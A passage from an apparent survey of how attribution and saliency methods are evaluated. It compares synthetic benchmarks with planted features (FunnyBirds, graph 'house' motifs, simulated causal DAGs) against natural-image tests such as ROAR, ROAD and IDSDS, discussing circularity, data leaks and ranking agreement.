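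Defenders of controlled tests can reply that a failure should start an investigation. Sometimes a small change reverses the result. Binder and colleagues cite a finding that Integrated Gradients, which failed the original check, passes if researchers keep the plus and minus signs of its attributions. When a method fails to find planted features, researchers should first check whether the network uses them, because Zhang and colleagues warn that it may not.

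The problem with this reply is that no test can rule out a method if researchers can excuse any failure by finding a task on which the method passes. Yona and Greenfeld suggest asking which method works best for a particular task instead of trying to rule methods out altogether. That would avoid many wrongful rejections, but a result about one task is weaker evidence about natural models than a result about the method in general would be.

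### Circular design

The way a benchmark designer generates the data or defines the right answer can build in a method's assumptions. Liu and colleagues point out two examples in their results. SHAP assumes that features are independent and tends to do well when they are. breakDown picks features greedily by their effect on the output, which suits the monotonicity metric, where it came first. The second advantage is tiny, though. breakDown scored 0.562 on monotonicity, while random weights scored 0.525, above LIME's 0.517, with standard deviations of about 0.02, so the metric hardly distinguishes the methods.

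The choice of ground truth matters more. One of the benchmark's metrics is the correlation between a method's attributions and the true Shapley values. On moderately correlated features, SHAP scored 0.81 and SHAPR, a version designed for correlated features, scored 0.93. Both methods are designed to estimate Shapley values, so these scores show that they work roughly as intended. The metric relies on the assumption that Shapley values describe what a model used, which the benchmark does not test.

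Shapley values can also be defined in more than one way. Suppose a model outputs its first feature, x₁, and a second feature, x₂, always equals x₁ in the data. Liu and colleagues' main definition is based on the model's expected output when only some features are known. Because knowing x₂ reveals x₁, each gets half the credit, even though the model ignores x₂. Their library also includes a definition that treats the unknown features as independent of the known ones, which gives x₁ all the credit. They describe the first definition as true to the data and the second as true to the model. A method that correctly gives x₂ no credit therefore loses points under the first definition.

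A method can do well on a metric that shares its definition and badly on another. On synthetic data modelled on a wine-ratings dataset, SHAPR came first at matching Shapley values, with a score of 0.945. It came last on a test that retrains the model without the features it ranked highest, scoring 0.549 against 0.698 for random weights. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining can mislead when features are strongly correlated, so the low score may come from the metric rather than from SHAPR.

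The same criticism applies when researchers test sparse autoencoders on toy data built by combining a few features, because sparse autoencoders represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few learned features.

Circularity does little harm if researchers treat the result as a test of whether the method works under its own assumptions. If a method fails that test, violated assumptions can't explain the failure. Synthetic data also let researchers violate an assumption gradually. Liu and colleagues did this by varying the correlation between features, and they advise developers to score new methods at several levels of correlation and on all five metrics. Varying the assumptions is probably the best answer to the charge of circularity, but it works only for assumptions that the designer has noticed.

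### False assurance

A planted feature is often the only thing in the data that predicts the label, and it may have a sharp outline and look much the same every time. A naturally trained model might instead rely on dozens of weak, overlapping clues, and a method that finds a dog pasted into an image could miss most of them. Critics have the same worry about language models with planted quirks.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* defends planted shapes by arguing that real photographs have no well-defined right answer. That is a good reason to plant features, but it doesn't show that planted features are as hard to find as natural ones. The benchmark's crowded *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds may make the shapes a little harder to find, but the class still depends on a single geometric shape.

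No one can measure the difference in difficulty directly without ground truth for natural models. Causal discovery, where algorithms work out from a table of measurements which variables cause which, shows how large such a difference can be. Researchers usually test these algorithms on simulated data, because they know the causes there. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that the usual simulations give most of the answer away. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops.)

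In these simulations each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. If A is the only cause of B, with weight w, then

variance of B = w² × (variance of A) + variance of B's noise

Suppose that A causes B, B causes C, every weight is 1.5, and A and all the noise terms have a variance of 1. Then B has a variance of 3.25 and C has a variance of about 8.3. Variance tends to grow from causes to effects, so sorting the variables by variance nearly puts them in causal order. In Reisach and colleagues' simulations, more than 94% of causal paths on average led from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. In a real dataset on protein signalling, the figure was 57%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

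Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple algorithm that sorts the variables by variance, then uses regression to decide which of the earlier variables affect each later one. On the simulated data, it did about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading algorithms. When they rescaled every variable to have the same variance, which doesn't change the causal relationships, NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM did far worse. On the protein data, no algorithm was consistently ahead.

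One protein dataset is weak evidence about real data in general, but the rescaling result doesn't depend on that dataset. Units are arbitrary, so an algorithm that infers different causes when distances are measured in yards instead of metres is unreliable, however well it scored in simulation.

Interpretability benchmarks should include a baseline that uses the data but ignores the network, to check whether the data alone reveals the answer. One such baseline is the map that marks everything except the background in Zhang and colleagues' colour-counting task. Liu and colleagues include random weights as a baseline, but these can't detect such a leak because they don't use the data. If an edge detector matches the leading methods on a benchmark, passing that benchmark is very weak evidence that a method explains the network.

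But baselines catch only the leaks that someone has thought of. Reisach and colleagues found that, even after rescaling, neighbouring variables in a simple chain of causes tend to be more strongly correlated further down the chain. A rule based on this pattern predicted the direction of the chain better than chance.

### Misdirected effort

A leak does more harm once researchers use the benchmark to decide which methods to develop, even if they don't know about the leak. NOTEARS looks for the diagram that predicts the data with the smallest squared error. Reisach and colleagues argue that this favours arrows pointing to high-variance variables, which are usually the correct arrows in simulations. NOTEARS did remarkably well on simulated data, and other researchers built many extensions of it. In a competition called Causality 4 Climate, ordinary regression on the raw data beat specialised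 causal discovery algorithms for a similar reason. The size of the regression coefficients indicated where the causal links were.

Liu and colleagues advise developing attribution methods on synthetic data first. A researcher following this advice might try twenty versions of a method and keep the one with the highest score. This helps on natural models only if the versions rank similarly there.

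In the seismic benchmark *SPBench*, the Kendall correlation between method rankings on synthetic and field data was 0.73 at best and only 0.24 for deblending, which means separating recordings of overlapping shots. At 0.73, the two rankings agree on the order of about 86% of pairs of methods. At 0.24 they agree on 62%, and chance would give 50%. With around ten methods, two random rankings would agree at least as well as the deblending ones about one time in five. Although the rankings changed, every method did better on the field version of deblending, by a median of 5.6 decibels, and every method did worse on the field version of filling in missing traces.

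The field data are only partly natural. For every task except suppressing ground waves, researchers artificially degraded real recordings, and for ground waves the reference answer comes from expert processing. Each method was also trained separately on the synthetic and the field data, so some of the change in ranking may reflect how well each method trains on a given dataset. Most attribution methods need no training, so they avoid that source of instability, but the networks they explain still differ between the two settings. The correlations show that picking the best method on synthetic data can be nearly useless, but they don't show how often that happens with saliency maps.

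Better synthetic data can sometimes preserve the ranking found on real data. In *GraphUniverse*, Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) studied neural networks that process graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. They measured properties of several real datasets, including the number of nodes per graph and how often connected nodes had the same type, then produced two synthetic counterparts for each dataset. Their own generator made about a thousand varied graphs that covered most of the real range of each property. An older generator, GraphWorld, made one large graph with the average values.

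The same models were ranked on the real and the synthetic data. Two simple models were left out because they always did badly and would have inflated the correlations. With GraphUniverse, the synthetic ranking correlated positively with the real one for every dataset, even though the synthetic task, sorting nodes into communities, was different from the original tasks. With GraphWorld, the correlation was negative for half of the datasets.

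The evidence is encouraging but small. It covers seven models and five or six datasets (Van Langendonck and colleagues give both numbers), and all but one of the datasets consist of molecules. GraphUniverse may also have done better than GraphWorld mostly because its task matches that of the real datasets, rather than because its graphs are more realistic. On GraphWorld's single graph, a model trains and is tested on the same structure, whereas the real datasets require it to handle graphs it has never seen. Some models did well at one task and poorly at the other.

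Designers of attribution benchmarks could likewise measure properties of natural data and networks and build test cases to match. But they can't test their generators as Van Langendonck and colleagues did, by comparing each generator's rankings with rankings on real tasks. That comparison relied on knowing the correct outputs, and the correct attributions for natural networks aren't known.

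## The case for testing on natural models directly, and how the rankings compare

Researchers who doubt synthetic benchmarks can test attribution methods on the natural model itself. Although they can't look up which parts of a photograph the network used, they can cover a part and see whether the output changes. For example, if a saliency map of a boat photograph marks the water as important and the boat as irrelevant, covering the water should change the output more than covering the boat. Because researchers can run this test on the kind of network and images they care about, they don't need to assume that results from an artificial case carry over.

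*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) takes this approach with ImageNet photographs. It describes evaluating explanation methods without ground truth as a chicken and egg problem. Interventions avoid this problem only if the output changes for the right reason, which has been hard to ensure.

### Deletion tests and unfamiliar images

In a typical deletion test, a researcher computes the saliency map for an image, then blanks out the pixels or patches a few at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and records the network's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output for the predicted class should fall quickly. Some versions start with the lowest-scored pixels instead, and the output should then stay high for as long as possible.

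A photograph full of grey holes is an out-of-distribution input, however, and the network may fail on it for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of holes reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so the original network must have failed largely because it had never seen such images.

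This matters more because some methods pick scattered pixels and others pick solid regions, and one kind of hole may disrupt a network more than the other.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), trains a new network for each combination of method and level of removal. They compute a map for each training and test image, replace the highest-scored pixels with the average colour, train a network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy is supposed to indicate a better method.

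On three large sets of photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the maps.

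ROAR requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs each. It reports ROAR results only for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, because ImageNet would have required too much retraining.

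A more serious drawback is that ROAR no longer tests the network that the maps explain, and Hooker and colleagues' own toy example shows the effect. They generated data with 16 features, four of which carried a signal about the label, and added some noise that all 16 shared. They fitted a linear model and deleted the 12 uninformative features first, which they regard as the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly when they kept the original model, but when they refitted it after each deletion, accuracy held until they started deleting the four useful features.

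Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence that tests without retraining mislead. But a linear model fitted to such data generally uses the 12 other features to cancel the shared noise, as Kindermans and colleagues' two-input model does by subtracting its second input. Deleting those features breaks the cancellation. The quick fall in accuracy therefore correctly reflects what the original model relied on, while ROAR shows which features contain information about the label. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as indicating the key features in a dataset more than measuring a particular model.

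Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That seems reasonable, but the reverse inference, that the pixels were uninformative if accuracy doesn't fall, is weaker. Suppose a network recognises cats by their ears and a map correctly marks the ears. After the ears are removed, a new network can learn to use the whiskers, so accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues expect such redundancy to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once enough pixels are removed to eliminate both ears and whiskers. An auditor who wants to know what the original network uses would still wrongly conclude that it doesn't use the ears.

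### Masks that give away the class

Retraining also creates a problem, because the retrained network can learn from the shape of the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task where the network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the holes appear on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can infer the answer from the holes, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

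They write this in terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For the class C, the mask M (the pattern of removed pixels) and the altered image x′:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask reveals about the class. The third is what the mask would add beyond the altered image. If the holes are all one conspicuous colour, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and doesn't offset the second.

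The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Rong and colleagues hide the holes by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each adjacent pixel and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. They then ranked eight attribution methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once the least important. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.01 when the holes had a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new filling. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first. They therefore skip the retraining, which cuts the computing time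 to about 1% of what it was and lets the test use the original network again. They call this version ROAD. Its rankings are more consistent, although two tests can also agree because they share a bias.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias in both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring a saliency map without looking at the image or the network can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. They also compared two ways of choosing which pixels to remove, neither of which used the network. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%.

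Song and colleagues prove that processing a map can improve its ROAR score while removing all its information about the network. Their example has two pixels, and only the first determines the label. The original maps mark whichever pixel the network relies on, which may be either. After processing, every map marks the first pixel. The processed maps reveal nothing about the network, but they score better because removing the first pixel always destroys the label information.

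The blurring results are somewhat less conclusive than the proof. A blurred map has no more information than the original, but it may be a more accurate estimate if blurring averages out noise. The rectangle result is harder to dismiss, and it casts doubt on the ROAR rankings. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which clearly ranked highest, tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. At least part of their lead may come from the shape of the regions they removed.

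### Testing with one missing patch

Hesse and colleagues designed their test, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), to avoid both unfamiliar images and leaking masks. They divide each photograph into a grid of 16 patches and proceed in four steps:

1. Take a trained network and train it a little further on ImageNet, with one randomly chosen patch blanked out in half of the images.
2. For each test image, blank out each patch in turn and record how far the network's score for the correct class drops. They use the logit, which is the score before softmax.
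3. Add up the method's attribution within each patch.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums.

The final score is the average over N images:

IDSDS = (1/N) × (sum over images of r(a, d))

Here *a* is the list of attribution sums for an image, *d* is the list of drops, and *r* is Spearman's correlation, so a perfect method would score 1.

After the extra training, images with one missing patch are no longer unlike those the network was trained on. Half of the training images are intact, which matches the test, where each damaged image is compared with an intact one. The missing patch is chosen at random, so its position gives no information about the class. The same network can be used to test every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

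The extra training still changes the network somewhat, and Hesse and colleagues measured by how much. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs went from 76.1% to 76.9%, and its accuracy with the most damaging patch removed rose from 42% to 54%. After the extra training, its confidence in the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG16. The two versions are probably similar enough for comparing methods, though someone auditing one particular network might want more assurance.

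Other design choices hardly affected the ranking of methods. Rankings with 4 and 16 patches correlated at 0.93, and those with 16 and 64 patches at 0.90. Filling the missing patch with random noise instead of a constant gave a correlation of 0.99 with the standard version, and filling it with a blur gave 0.96.

### What IDSDS found

Hesse and colleagues tested 23 methods. Among post-hoc methods, which explain an ordinary network after training, Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline (random pixel values) scored highest on ResNet-50, at 0.255. GradCAM followed at 0.236, and Integrated Gradients with a black (all-zero) baseline scored 0.196. SmoothGrad-Squared applied to Integrated Gradients, one of the variants that did so well on ROAR, scored only 0.075.

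BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable, scored 0.797. It examines small patches of the image separately and adds up the evidence from each, so its attributions can report those contributions directly. B-cos, another network designed to be explainable, scored 0.314. BagNet's result is a useful check on the test, because a method that can read off how a network reached its answer ought to score well. However, the test also favours BagNet because it deletes one patch at a time, and BagNet treats patches almost independently. That simplicity makes BagNet less accurate than ResNet-50, at 68% against 77%.

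A score of 0.255 is less poor than it looks, because high scores are hard to reach on this scale. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) scored a map that gave the exact size of every change in the output but not its direction. This map reached 0.38 on ResNet-50, 0.67 on VGG16 and just 0.06 on ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier. Removing a patch can raise the score for the correct class, and a method that confuses such patches with important ones loses a lot on IDSDS. Spearman's correlation also penalizes a mix-up between two patches of sky as heavily as one between a dog's head and its legs.

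The scores depended heavily on the network. Hesse and colleagues tested ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers and found that scores fell as depth increased. A wider ResNet-50 also lowered scores for almost all methods, while removing batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal activity, raised scores. In Lei You's tests on the full set of 50,000 ImageNet images, Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline scored 0.49 on VGG16, 0.25 on ResNet-50 and 0.14 on ViT-B/16. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst post-hoc methods on ResNet-50. Synthetic benchmarks often use small networks, so their scores may overstate how well methods work on large ones, even if the planted features are as hard to find as natural ones.

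### FunnyBirds, the synthetic counterpart

The same researchers, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, had already built a synthetic benchmark with a very similar test, *FunnyBirds* (2023). It has 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Each rendered image shows a bird from a random viewpoint, with random lighting and background objects. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. The benchmark is still in use. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) evaluates a new method on it with the three networks that come with the benchmark.

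Because the birds are computer drawings, researchers can remove a beak and render the picture again without leaving a hole. Half of the training images had up to five parts removed at random, so the networks had already seen incomplete birds. If the remaining parts matched several species, the networks learned to treat all of those species as possible answers.

FunnyBirds has several tests. Some use planted ground truth, checking whether a map marks a set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species. Its single-deletion test works like IDSDS. Researchers remove each of the five parts in turn, record how far the score for the correct species drops, and correlate the drops with the attribution to each part. They then rescale the average correlation:

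score = 1/2 + (average correlation)/2

A score of 0.5 therefore means no relation. Integrated Gradients scored 0.59 on ResNet-50, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.17.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that FunnyBirds doesn't fully represent natural images and recommend using it alongside tests on real photographs. They also write that their findings "appear to translate well to real data", mainly because several match earlier results. A year later, they ran 19 post-hoc methods on a ResNet-50 with both kinds of test, which allowed a direct comparison.

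### How the rankings compare

The table shows eight of the 19 methods. It gives the FunnyBirds scores as ordinary correlations so that both columns use the same scale. The last column gives each method's rank on an ordinary deletion test, which removes patches one after another from the same photographs without extra training.

| Method | FunnyBirds correlation (place) | IDSDS (place) | Place on ordinary deletion test |
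|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.17 (1) | 0.20 (5) | 18 |
| RISE | 0.15 (2) | 0.13 (7) | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.12 (3) | 0.26 (1) | 15 |
| GradCAM | 0.11 (tied 5) | 0.24 (tied 2) | tied 1 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.09 (10) | 0.07 (15) | 19 |
| Plain gradient, ignoring sign | 0.03 (15) | 0.13 (8) | 16 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline, ignoring sign | 0.03 (16) | 0.13 (9) | 11 |
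| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | −0.04 (19) | 0.05 (18) | 14 |

(RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the results.)

The rankings from FunnyBirds, which uses cartoon birds, and IDSDS, which uses photographs, agree fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.67 across all 19 methods. Five of the six best methods on IDSDS are among the seven best on FunnyBirds. The top method on FunnyBirds scores 0.196 on IDSDS, where the best score is 0.255.

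The agreement across 19 methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 19 are variations on five: Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, RISE and GradCAM. With only the basic version of each, the correlation is 0.6, and five methods in random order would agree at least that well about one time in six. Among the six best methods on photographs, the correlation is only about 0.26, so FunnyBirds seems more useful for separating good methods from bad ones than for choosing between good ones.

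Some of the disagreement is probably noise. The rescaled FunnyBirds score of Integrated Gradients changed by 0.022 when Hesse and colleagues retrained ResNet-50, and by 0.032 with a larger set of test images. The methods ranked third to tenth are all within 0.017 of each other on that scale, so their order could easily change.

One reversal looks more systematic. Integrated Gradients did better with a black baseline on FunnyBirds but with a uniform baseline on photographs, so a researcher who used FunnyBirds to choose the baseline would pick the worse one for photographs. RISE did better with a black baseline on both. Other findings carried over well. Adding SmoothGrad to Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients or a variant of GradCAM lowered the score on both tests. Hesse and colleagues also tried ignoring the sign of the attributions for five methods, and for four of them this moved the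 score in the same direction on both tests.

In these data, the choice of test matters more than the choice of images. IDSDS and the ordinary deletion test use the same photographs, but their rankings correlate at only 0.37. Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline is first on one and fifteenth on the other. The model's unfamiliarity with altered images explains little of this difference, because single-patch deletion without extra training gives nearly the same ranking as IDSDS (correlation 0.89).

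A more likely cause is that the ordinary test keeps using the map of the intact photograph after most of the photograph is gone. When Hesse and colleagues computed a new map after each removal, Gradient × Input and both versions of Integrated Gradients became the best methods. Two natural tests can disagree even more than a synthetic benchmark and a natural test do, so low agreement with a single natural test is weak evidence against a synthetic benchmark.

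The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism either. FunnyBirds uses five parts of different shapes, and IDSDS uses 16 equal squares. Removing a beak in FunnyBirds leaves a normal-looking picture, while removing a patch in IDSDS leaves a blank square. FunnyBirds has 50 classes and IDSDS has 1,000, and the networks learned from different images. Any of these differences could have changed the ranking or cancelled out an effect of realism.

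The two tests also agree on the large differences between networks. Both scored BagNet above B-cos, and B-cos above any post-hoc method on ResNet-50. Both generally gave higher scores on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. They disagree about the transformer, ViT-B/16, which is more modern than VGG16 and ResNet-50. On the birds, four of the five methods tested on both ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 scored higher on ViT-B/16, but on photographs, scores were lower on the transformer.

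### The same methods on both benchmarks in 2026

In August 2026, Lei You ran a second comparison to evaluate DECAF, a new attribution method. DECAF gradually reveals an image twice, once intact and once with a feature changed, and tracks the difference in the network's output. Lei You scored DECAF and other methods on FunnyBirds and IDSDS, averaging over ResNet-50, VGG16 and ViT-B/16.

The agreement was much worse for existing methods. Four of them came out in exactly the opposite order:

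| Method | FunnyBirds images | IDSDS |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.271 | 0.242 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.200 | 0.295 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.341 |

The correlation between the two rankings depends heavily on which methods are compared. With five more general-purpose methods and variants, the Spearman correlation is 0.15. Four of the five hold the same places in both rankings, including SmoothGrad in last place. The fifth, RISE with a uniform baseline, falls from second on the birds to seventh on photographs. The low correlation therefore comes from the two versions of RISE, DeepLIFT, and Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline. Also including three versions of DECAF and two other methods that work by altering the input raises the correlation to 0.67.

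This comparison confirms that the better baseline for Integrated Gradients differs between the synthetic birds and photographs. It is weaker evidence on whether the original FunnyBirds ranking carries over, because Lei You's main comparison didn't remove parts the way the benchmark does. It instead filled in each part from the surrounding pixels or covered it with background texture. The FunnyBirds networks had trained on birds with parts missing, not painted over, so the altered pictures may have been unlike their training images. Some of the drop from 0.67 to 0.15 may therefore come from the changed test, as well as from the different methods and networks.

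The study also shows how much a method gains when its procedure resembles the test. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by deleting groups of patches, scored highest on photographs (0.447), where the test used the same kind of deletion. On the birds, where the test altered the parts differently, it scored 0.299, slightly below RISE.

### One definition of importance

IDSDS uses the effect of deleting one patch as the ground truth, but that is only one definition of importance. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and either would be enough for the network to answer "dog". Deleting either one may barely change the output, so the test would count both as unimportant. Shapley values would give each dog some credit, because they also include cases where the other dog is missing. A method that correctly estimated Shapley values would therefore lose points on IDSDS.

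Hesse and colleagues reply that the only exact account of a network is the network itself, which is too complicated for people to understand. Any usable explanation must therefore simplify, and there is no single right degree of simplification. Interventions are a standard way to estimate causal effects, and an attribution map already scores each region separately, so it makes sense to check those scores by changing one region at a time.

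This is a good reason to accept deletion as a definition, but different definitions aren't interchangeable, because a part such as the beak has no definite importance until someone specifies what replaces it. In Lei You's results on cartoon birds, a map that recorded how much the output changed when one part was altered had a correlation of 0.91 with the test's answer when the test altered parts in the same way. When the test painted over parts of the same birds instead, the correlation was 0.32.

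The reply works best when the user's question matches the test. If someone wants to know whether hiding part of a photograph would change a network's answer, the effect of hiding it is correct by definition. But they may not need an attribution method to find that out. Testing all 16 patches directly takes 17 runs of the network, while Lei You's version of RISE took 512 and still got the order mostly wrong. Attribution methods are more useful for finer detail, where testing every pixel would take too long, but IDSDS can't check whether a method distributes importance correctly within a patch.

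## Does the trained model use the feature that was planted?

Planted features allow a finer check than IDSDS because the designers know exactly which pixels, words or connections they added to the data. However, the trained network may not use a planted feature, as happened with Zhang and colleagues' two-image network. Faithful methods then score badly, while methods that merely pick out conspicuous shapes score well. Because these scores are wrong even for the benchmark's own network, they are not a sound basis for predicting results on natural models.

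### Houses hidden in graphs

The clearest examples come from graph neural networks, where an explanation marks the nodes or edges that mattered to the output. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) reports that GNNExplainer, the first explanation method designed for these networks, was introduced in 2019 with a set of synthetic tests. Its developers generated random graphs, planted small shapes in them, and used the shapes to determine the labels. A popular shape is the "house", a square with a triangle on top, with five nodes and six edges. In the answer key, the whole house is the correct explanation. Tortorella (2025) describes scoring against such answer keys as still the typical procedure.

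Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, identified several ways a planted ground truth can fail. The graph may contain more evidence than the network needs, the network may be too poorly trained to have learned the intended rule, or the explanation may be so obvious that a trivial method finds it. In response, they built three benchmarks. *BAGEL* (2022), a later benchmark, raises the same doubt about whether a model used the supposed ground truth.

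*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) also reports common pitfalls in how researchers generate the synthetic data, which metrics they use, and how they present explanations.

A graph can contain more evidence than the network needs. For example, if triangles appear in the data only as parts of houses, the network can identify a house from its triangle without detecting the square.

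Suppose a network uses only the triangle. A faithful explanation then marks three of the house's five nodes. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) scores explanations with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of nodes that the explanation and the answer key share by the number that appear in either. The faithful explanation scores 3/5, or 0.6. An explanation that marks the entire house scores a perfect 1, although the network didn't use two of its nodes.

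A network may not even need the triangle. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, studied four datasets with planted shapes. In one of them, BA2Motif, each graph has 25 nodes and contains either a house, which has six edges, or a ring of five nodes, which has five. The graphs are otherwise the same size, so a graph with a house has 26 edges and an average of 2.08 connections per node, while a graph with a ring has 25 edges and an average of 2. A network can therefore get every answer right by counting edges. The average number of connections per node also separates the classes perfectly in two of the other three datasets.

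Fontanesi and colleagues trained three types of network, all of which reached 100% accuracy, and scored two explanation methods against both the official key and a new one that marks the nodes with the most connections. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for BA2Motif:

| Network | Method | Official key | Most-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | 1.00 |
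| GESN | CAM | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| GC | Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| GC | CAM | 0.84 | 0.97 |

(CAM, a relative of GradCAM, reports how much each node contributed to the network's final score.)

Both methods look mediocre on GESN when scored against the official key, but perfect when scored against the other key. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned to use the number of connections and that GIN and GC mostly learned the intended rule.

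The argument is partly circular, since it uses explanation methods to find out what the networks learned and then uses the networks to judge the methods. Integrated Gradients also scored 1.00 against the new key for GIN on the other two datasets with the shortcut. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this to a bias of gradients toward well-connected nodes when the nodes have no meaningful features, and the same bias could explain some of the GESN results. A direct test would be to add one edge to a graph with a ring, without creating a triangle or a square, and check whether the network's prediction changes to "house".

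In the fourth dataset, the classes differ in the colour of the house, so a network can't tell them apart by counting connections. Both methods scored at least 0.94 on it for all three networks, so the low scores on the other datasets probably came from the key rather than the methods. Whether a key is right can therefore depend on the type of network, and it may also depend on the random starting weights. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* reports that graph networks built to explain themselves give inconsistent explanations when trained from different random seeds, and attributes this to redundancy.

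### Answers that a trivial method can find

Agarwal and colleagues also write that trivial baselines, such as picking random nodes or edges, can recover some of the planted answers. This isn't a universal problem, since random scores did no better than chance on Fontanesi and colleagues' four datasets. *GraphFramEx* compared explanation methods on tasks where the network classifies individual nodes, and a slightly more sophisticated baseline, personalised PageRank, did best on the synthetic benchmarks. It scores nodes by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the node in question would visit them. Because it uses only the graph and ignores the network, it can't explain the network, yet a researcher who chose a method by its synthetic score would have picked it. Gradient-based methods did better on tasks with a more complex graph structure.

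To address this, Agarwal and colleagues built ShapeGGen, a generator that labels each node by how many planted shapes touch its immediate neighbourhood. This labelling is meant to give every node a single correct explanation. They also score an explanation against every valid answer key and keep the best match, which helps when a molecule has two chemical groups that would each justify the label. But both measures concern only the data, so a network trained to count houses might still count triangles instead.

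Eight explanation methods were more faithful on ShapeGGen's graphs than on real ones, and their unfaithfulness was about 60% lower when the planted shape was a triangle than when it was a house. Agarwal and colleagues measure faithfulness by keeping only the parts of the graph a method ranks highest and checking how much the network's output changes, so these results don't depend on the benchmark's answer key. The results suggest that scores from small planted shapes are too optimistic.

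There is also evidence that the traditional keys are good enough for ranking methods. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scores methods both against the key and by intervention, which tests whether an explanation is sufficient for the network's prediction and whether the prediction depends on it. The two rankings were highly correlated on two datasets with planted shapes and one of molecules. We would expect this if the networks used roughly the parts in the key. But a method that marks a whole house could pass both tests even if the network needed only the triangle, so agreement between the rankings doesn't show that the key is exact.

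### Forcing the network to use the feature

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues change natural data so that no network can be accurate without using the planted feature. First they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A network that relies only on the original image can then be right at most r or 1 − r of the time, whichever is larger. Then they alter the images to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image in the positive class.

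When r is 0.5, the new labels are coin tosses. A network that uses only the original picture gets about half of them right, so one that gets 95% right must be using the watermark. With a couple of hundred test images, luck is not a realistic explanation.

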